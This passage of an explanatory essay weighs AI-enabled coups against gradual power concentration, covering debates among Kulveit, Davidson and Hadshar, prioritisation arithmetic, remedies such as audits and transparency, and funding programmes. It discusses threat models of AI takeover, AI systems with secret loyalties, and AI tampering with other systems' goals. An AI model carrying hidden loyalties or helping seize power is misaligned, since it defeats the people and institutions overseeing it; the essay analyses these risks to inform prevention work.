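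Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because investors may struggle to keep a fair share of a radically changing economy, and because property rights and taxes both depend on the state. Davidson answered that this is already true. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses their savings can survive if they still earn wages, but someone with no other income might starve. The commenter also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another reply was that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would favour the humans who are allowed to invest. This makes the restriction an argument for gradual power concentration, although it was raised to support gradual disempowerment.

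Kulveit also argued that money doesn't guarantee control over culture, because culture shapes what people want. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk despite the enormous difference in wealth. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI that produces culture.

They also disagreed about the state. Kulveit thought government AI would serve either the state as an institution, leaving officials to rubber-stamp its decisions, or particular people such as the president. The second would amount to a personal dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to fight it. He cited the British monarchy as an example of formal power becoming empty, but another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. The commenter noted that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings had seen Louis XVI executed.

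Another co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they would enjoy wealth and power for a century and then let their AI do as it pleased. Rivals who wanted to keep up would feel pressure to do the same.

Davidson tried to construct the best version of the opposing case. He imagined AI companies refusing to sell honest AI because it made them look bad, and leaders preferring AI that flattered them. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, and guessed that it was one tenth as likely as extreme power concentration. Extreme power concentration includes both coups and gradual power concentration, so his guess is not a reason to rank coups higher.

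### Why voters and elites might not resist

Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from extreme power concentration. They have votes, money and political connections, so one might expect them to stop it. 80,000 Hours counts this among the main reasons for hope.

Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why institutions, voters and elites might fail to prevent power concentration. Change could be too fast for institutions to respond, especially in a sudden power grab. In slower scenarios, voters might care more about other things. People who have lost their jobs might demand bigger handouts without thinking to ask for stronger checks on power, and others might vote mainly on whether AI systems deserve rights. Elites could be preoccupied with the threat of war, and might not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a deal that would shut them out for good.

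Some people might also accept the change because it made them rich. If the returns to capital were enormous, anyone with savings could become very wealthy, and those at the top could afford to buy off potential opponents. By the time people objected, strikes and uprisings might no longer work, and a government that cancelled an election might suffer no economic harm.

Hadshar accepts that people would "fight tooth and nail" if they could easily see what was happening and had no more pressing worries. Her answer to the objection therefore depends heavily on people being confused or distracted. The persuasion experiments suggest that covert argument by chatbots confuses people less than many feared, but secrecy and speed could still keep people from noticing in time.

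## Which risk to work on first

The more dangerous of two risks isn't always the one to work on first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy 90% of the future's value, while a gradual concentration of power has a 15% chance and would destroy 40%. The gradual risk is worse, with an expected loss of 6% of the future's value compared with 4.5% for the coup. But if later work, with better information and better AI, will remove two thirds of the gradual risk whatever anyone does today, then today's work can reduce only the remaining 2 percentage points, and the coup is the risk to work on first.

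With these numbers, the order changes if later work would remove more than a quarter of the gradual risk. If later work would also remove half of the coup risk, that threshold rises to five eighths. The choice also depends on how much one more person can achieve, since a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a poor choice. Longtermists who agree on how bad the two routes are can still disagree about where to start.

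### Can the gradual route wait?

Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that work on gradual problems can be left until later, which he calls "punting". By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or AI systems will be trying to make it succeed. When people lose influence gradually, he argues, they have time to see what is going wrong. They would understand the problem much better than anyone does today, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it.

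He was writing about gradual disempowerment, though, and the argument is weaker for gradual power concentration. Davidson points out that if everyone is losing influence, everyone has a strong reason to stop it. But when power is concentrating, the few people gaining influence have a reason to let the process continue, and they probably control the best AI. Everyone else might have to rely on weaker systems, or on systems that the winners built.

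Hadshar questions the other half of the argument, that work on coups is urgent. She told 80,000 Hours that power grabs may often come at the end of a long, messy process, when the world already looks very different. Some new organisation of humans and AI systems might seize power, which would make today's plans for protecting the US government from coups irrelevant. In *New 80k problem profile*, she adds that epistemic interference might have an "early-ish point of no return". If so, that part of the gradual route could be more urgent than coups.

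She also gives reasons to postpone some of the work on gradual routes. Economic changes could take a long time and pass through several stages, so they are harder to predict and influence now. If the world changes radically before a problem arrives, a lot of AI labour will also be available to work on it, whereas only people today can work on the early problems. She still wants some people to think in advance about how to run an economy that doesn't depend on human labour.

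But if power grabs come late, AI labour could help prevent them too, so Hadshar's view of the timing is also a reason to postpone some work on coups. On the other hand, Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, suggested that deliberate plots are more worrying than structural change because they involve an opponent who adapts. Hadshar wasn't sure how sharp the distinction was, but she agreed when she had to choose, and she expects powerful people to pursue power strategically.

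### What can we leave to later AI?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a more general test, which is to start work on a problem now if it will arrive before AI can help with it, or if a chance to solve it will disappear before then. They are responding to the view that only alignment needs work now, because misaligned superintelligent AI would take over anyway and aligned AI could solve every other problem. They accept this reasoning for some projects. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, for example, spending more on searching for drugs by hand today has limited value.

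They think concentration of power meets both conditions. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. That person would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody could ask it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities could also disappear early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how far they build up drone armies later. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

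Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee is better for anyone who values the first 20% more than each later 20%. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should control the government, but people who gain power from AI will be less willing to accept limits on that power.

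This last argument applies to future magnates as well as to coup plotters. It is probably easier to agree on how to tax enormous AI fortunes before anyone has one. An agreement to have a tax system for a fully automated economy might need to come early, though the details might wait, since AI could help design them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that early work can affect who gets help from superintelligent AI, and how soon. During an intelligence explosion, getting that help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal. Davidson's plan to use AI to help with gradual problems therefore requires some work now, so that the people who need that help can get it.

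### Which scenarios need an intelligence explosion?

The speed of AI progress affects both which routes are likely and how much time people have to respond. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that only some of the scenarios she worries about need a large intelligence explosion.

| Scenario | Does it need a large intelligence explosion? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company secretly builds a robot army and takes over the world | Yes | The company needs to become far more capable than everyone else very quickly |
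| A company or country outgrows the rest of the world | Yes, quite a large one | It has to keep growing much faster than everyone else |
| A head of state makes military AI personally loyal | No | Several evenly matched companies could supply the AI |
| The executives of several AI companies share control | No | No single company needs a lead |
| Governments stop depending on their citizens' work | No | This could happen late, after a long gradual period |
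| Control over information slowly adds to some people's power | No, and it may matter more without one | The feedback takes time to build up |

Hadshar would worry much less if the world kept changing at today's pace, because she thinks institutions could then respond in time. But she finds that scenario implausible, and expects technology to change much faster than it does now even without an intelligence explosion.

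Slow change can also be dangerous. Qureshi described an idea from a blog post by Anton Leicht that governments might at first, out of habit and conviction, keep supporting people who no longer produce anything. A generation later, the people in charge might ask why they should continue. Hadshar agreed that this was a worry and said rich countries' aid budgets already suggest that those countries don't care much about the poor.

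Slower progress therefore makes gradual routes a larger share of the total risk, but it also gives people longer to deal with them. A very fast intelligence explosion would make a coup by an AI company more likely and leave little time to add safeguards once the explosion had begun, so anyone who expects fast progress has a stronger reason to work on coups now. Someone who expects slow progress might consider the gradual routes more dangerous and still agree with Davidson that much of the work on them can wait.

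### How fast is AI research speeding up?

OpenAI already uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and in September 2026 it published an account of how it does this (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). At the same time, its chief scientist warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

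Using AI in AI research makes an intelligence explosion more credible, but we can't tell from this alone how much faster research is going. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the computing power available for experiments and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

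A company would also need a large lead to take over the world alone. Comparing companies' released models can't rule out such a lead, because a company planning a coup would use its best internal model, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them.

Even a short lead could become important if progress sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if current trends continue until AI matches human researchers, the total research effort of AI systems will then grow at least 25-fold a year. If two companies both grew 25-fold a year and one was three months ahead, the leader would have about 2.2 times as much AI research effort as its rival (25^(1/4)). If both grew ten times as fast and the gap stayed at three months, the leader would have about 3,100 times as much (25^(10/4)).

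Limits on computing power could stop growth long before that. But the example shows why a close race between companies would be only weak evidence that none could dominate later. It would be even less reassuring about a head of state who wants a loyal army, because that plan doesn't depend on any company having a lead.

### Which remedies help with both routes?

Because Hadshar is unsure which route matters most, she would probably prioritise remedies that help with several, which some of the best-known proposals don't. Testing AI for secret loyalties could prevent a coup by a secretly loyal army, but Hadshar says it wouldn't help much with gradual disempowerment. It also couldn't stop an army whose loyalty to the president was official policy. But 80,000 Hours notes that these audits also reduce the risk of AI takeover, because they make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper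 with the goals of other AI.

In its earlier profile on power grabs, 80,000 Hours also suggested that military AI should have principles against attacking civilians and need several independent authorisations before taking extreme actions. A broader proposal is to train AI to follow the law. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists some difficulties with this. An AI system might get an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to reject, or a lawful order that would concentrate power. Law-following AI might stop many coups, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from legally building a monopoly or a vast fortune.

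Other remedies mainly address the economic route. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income without relying on new handouts every year. This could reduce the harm from the intelligence curse, but a ruler with a loyal army could seize the investments.

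Transparency could help guard against both AI coups and gradual power concentration. Hadshar suggests in *New 80k problem profile* that people should be able to find out who is using which AI capabilities and how much computing power they are using. That information might expose an executive who was secretly using a company's AI to plan a coup. It might also show that one company was pulling away from its competitors early enough for others to act.

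If Hadshar had to choose one area, she would work on improving people's ability to understand events, including through AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have very capable AI. These measures could help against coups, economic concentration and other dangers from AI. But a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she is more confident in the broad aims than in any specific measure.

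One commenter on *New 80k problem profile* preferred to ban superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe, and criticised 80,000 Hours for leaving this option out. An effective ban would reduce the danger from both AI coups and gradual power concentration. Hadshar replied that power might become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence. A ban might therefore have to cover AGI, which might mean stopping AI development quite soon.

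### When a remedy only changes who takes over

Some measures may make one group less likely to seize power but another more likely. Government oversight of AI companies could prevent a coup by a chief executive, but it could also give officials more opportunity to misuse the companies' AI. If, to use invented numbers again, oversight cut the chance of a company coup from 3% to 1% but raised the chance of a government coup from 2% to 4%, the total would still be 5%.

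Audits could have the same effect. Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that secretly keeps the ability to switch off its AI if a government uses it to seize power. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would remove this protection too. Longview Philanthropy also warns that a state could use integrity checks on AI systems to control how companies train them.

A measure that leaves the total risk unchanged could still be worthwhile if one of the possible rulers would be much worse. But Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people disagree about whether they would rather have Google or the US government as world dictator, and she doesn't think there is a robust answer. It may be safer to give neither sole control. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that when AI is too dangerous to release widely, companies could share it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

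### Where people and money are going

As of July 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed extreme power concentration, which includes both coups and slower routes, as a core problem, and gradual disempowerment only as an emerging priority. The listing therefore doesn't rank coups above slower routes. At most, it ranks the danger of a few humans gaining control above the danger of humans in general losing it. Even that interpretation is weakly supported, since Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she separates human power from AI power mainly to keep the subject manageable.

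Few people work on either route. In a 2026 version of its profile, 80,000 Hours says it knows of a few dozen people working to reduce AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

In her 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that extreme power concentration gets so little attention that working on it could be competitive even if it were only a hundredth as important as preventing extinction. The headcounts of 1,000 and a few dozen give a lower ratio, roughly 30 to 1, if an extra person's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of people already working on a problem. The ratio would be higher if most of the few dozen work on power concentration only part-time. This argument supports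 work on power concentration as a whole and doesn't favour either AI coups or gradual concentration.

Funding seems to be growing. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on 1 February 2026, offered funding, expert advice and help setting up projects. The Future of Life Institute has also funded work on power concentration, including an index of how AI contributes to it under different types of government.

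Longview's AI programme officer wrote in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* (2026) that such concentration may be one of the world's most important and neglected problems. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards it could plausibly happen within five years. Its funding round for work on the problem closed on 2 July 2026. Longview expected typical grants to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year, and offered to support people moving into the field, usually for around three months.

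Longview's twelve priority areas cover both AI coups and gradual power concentration. They include secret loyalties and autonomous weapons, but also AI tools that inform citizens and the economics of a world with much less human work. Longview didn't rank the areas by importance or announce a total budget that would show how much it planned to spend on each.

Despite ranking the problem so highly, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep it in mind in their existing work rather than switch to it. The research is at an early stage, and badly planned efforts could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. But for people well placed to work on the problem, 80,000 Hours thinks doing so is probably the best option.
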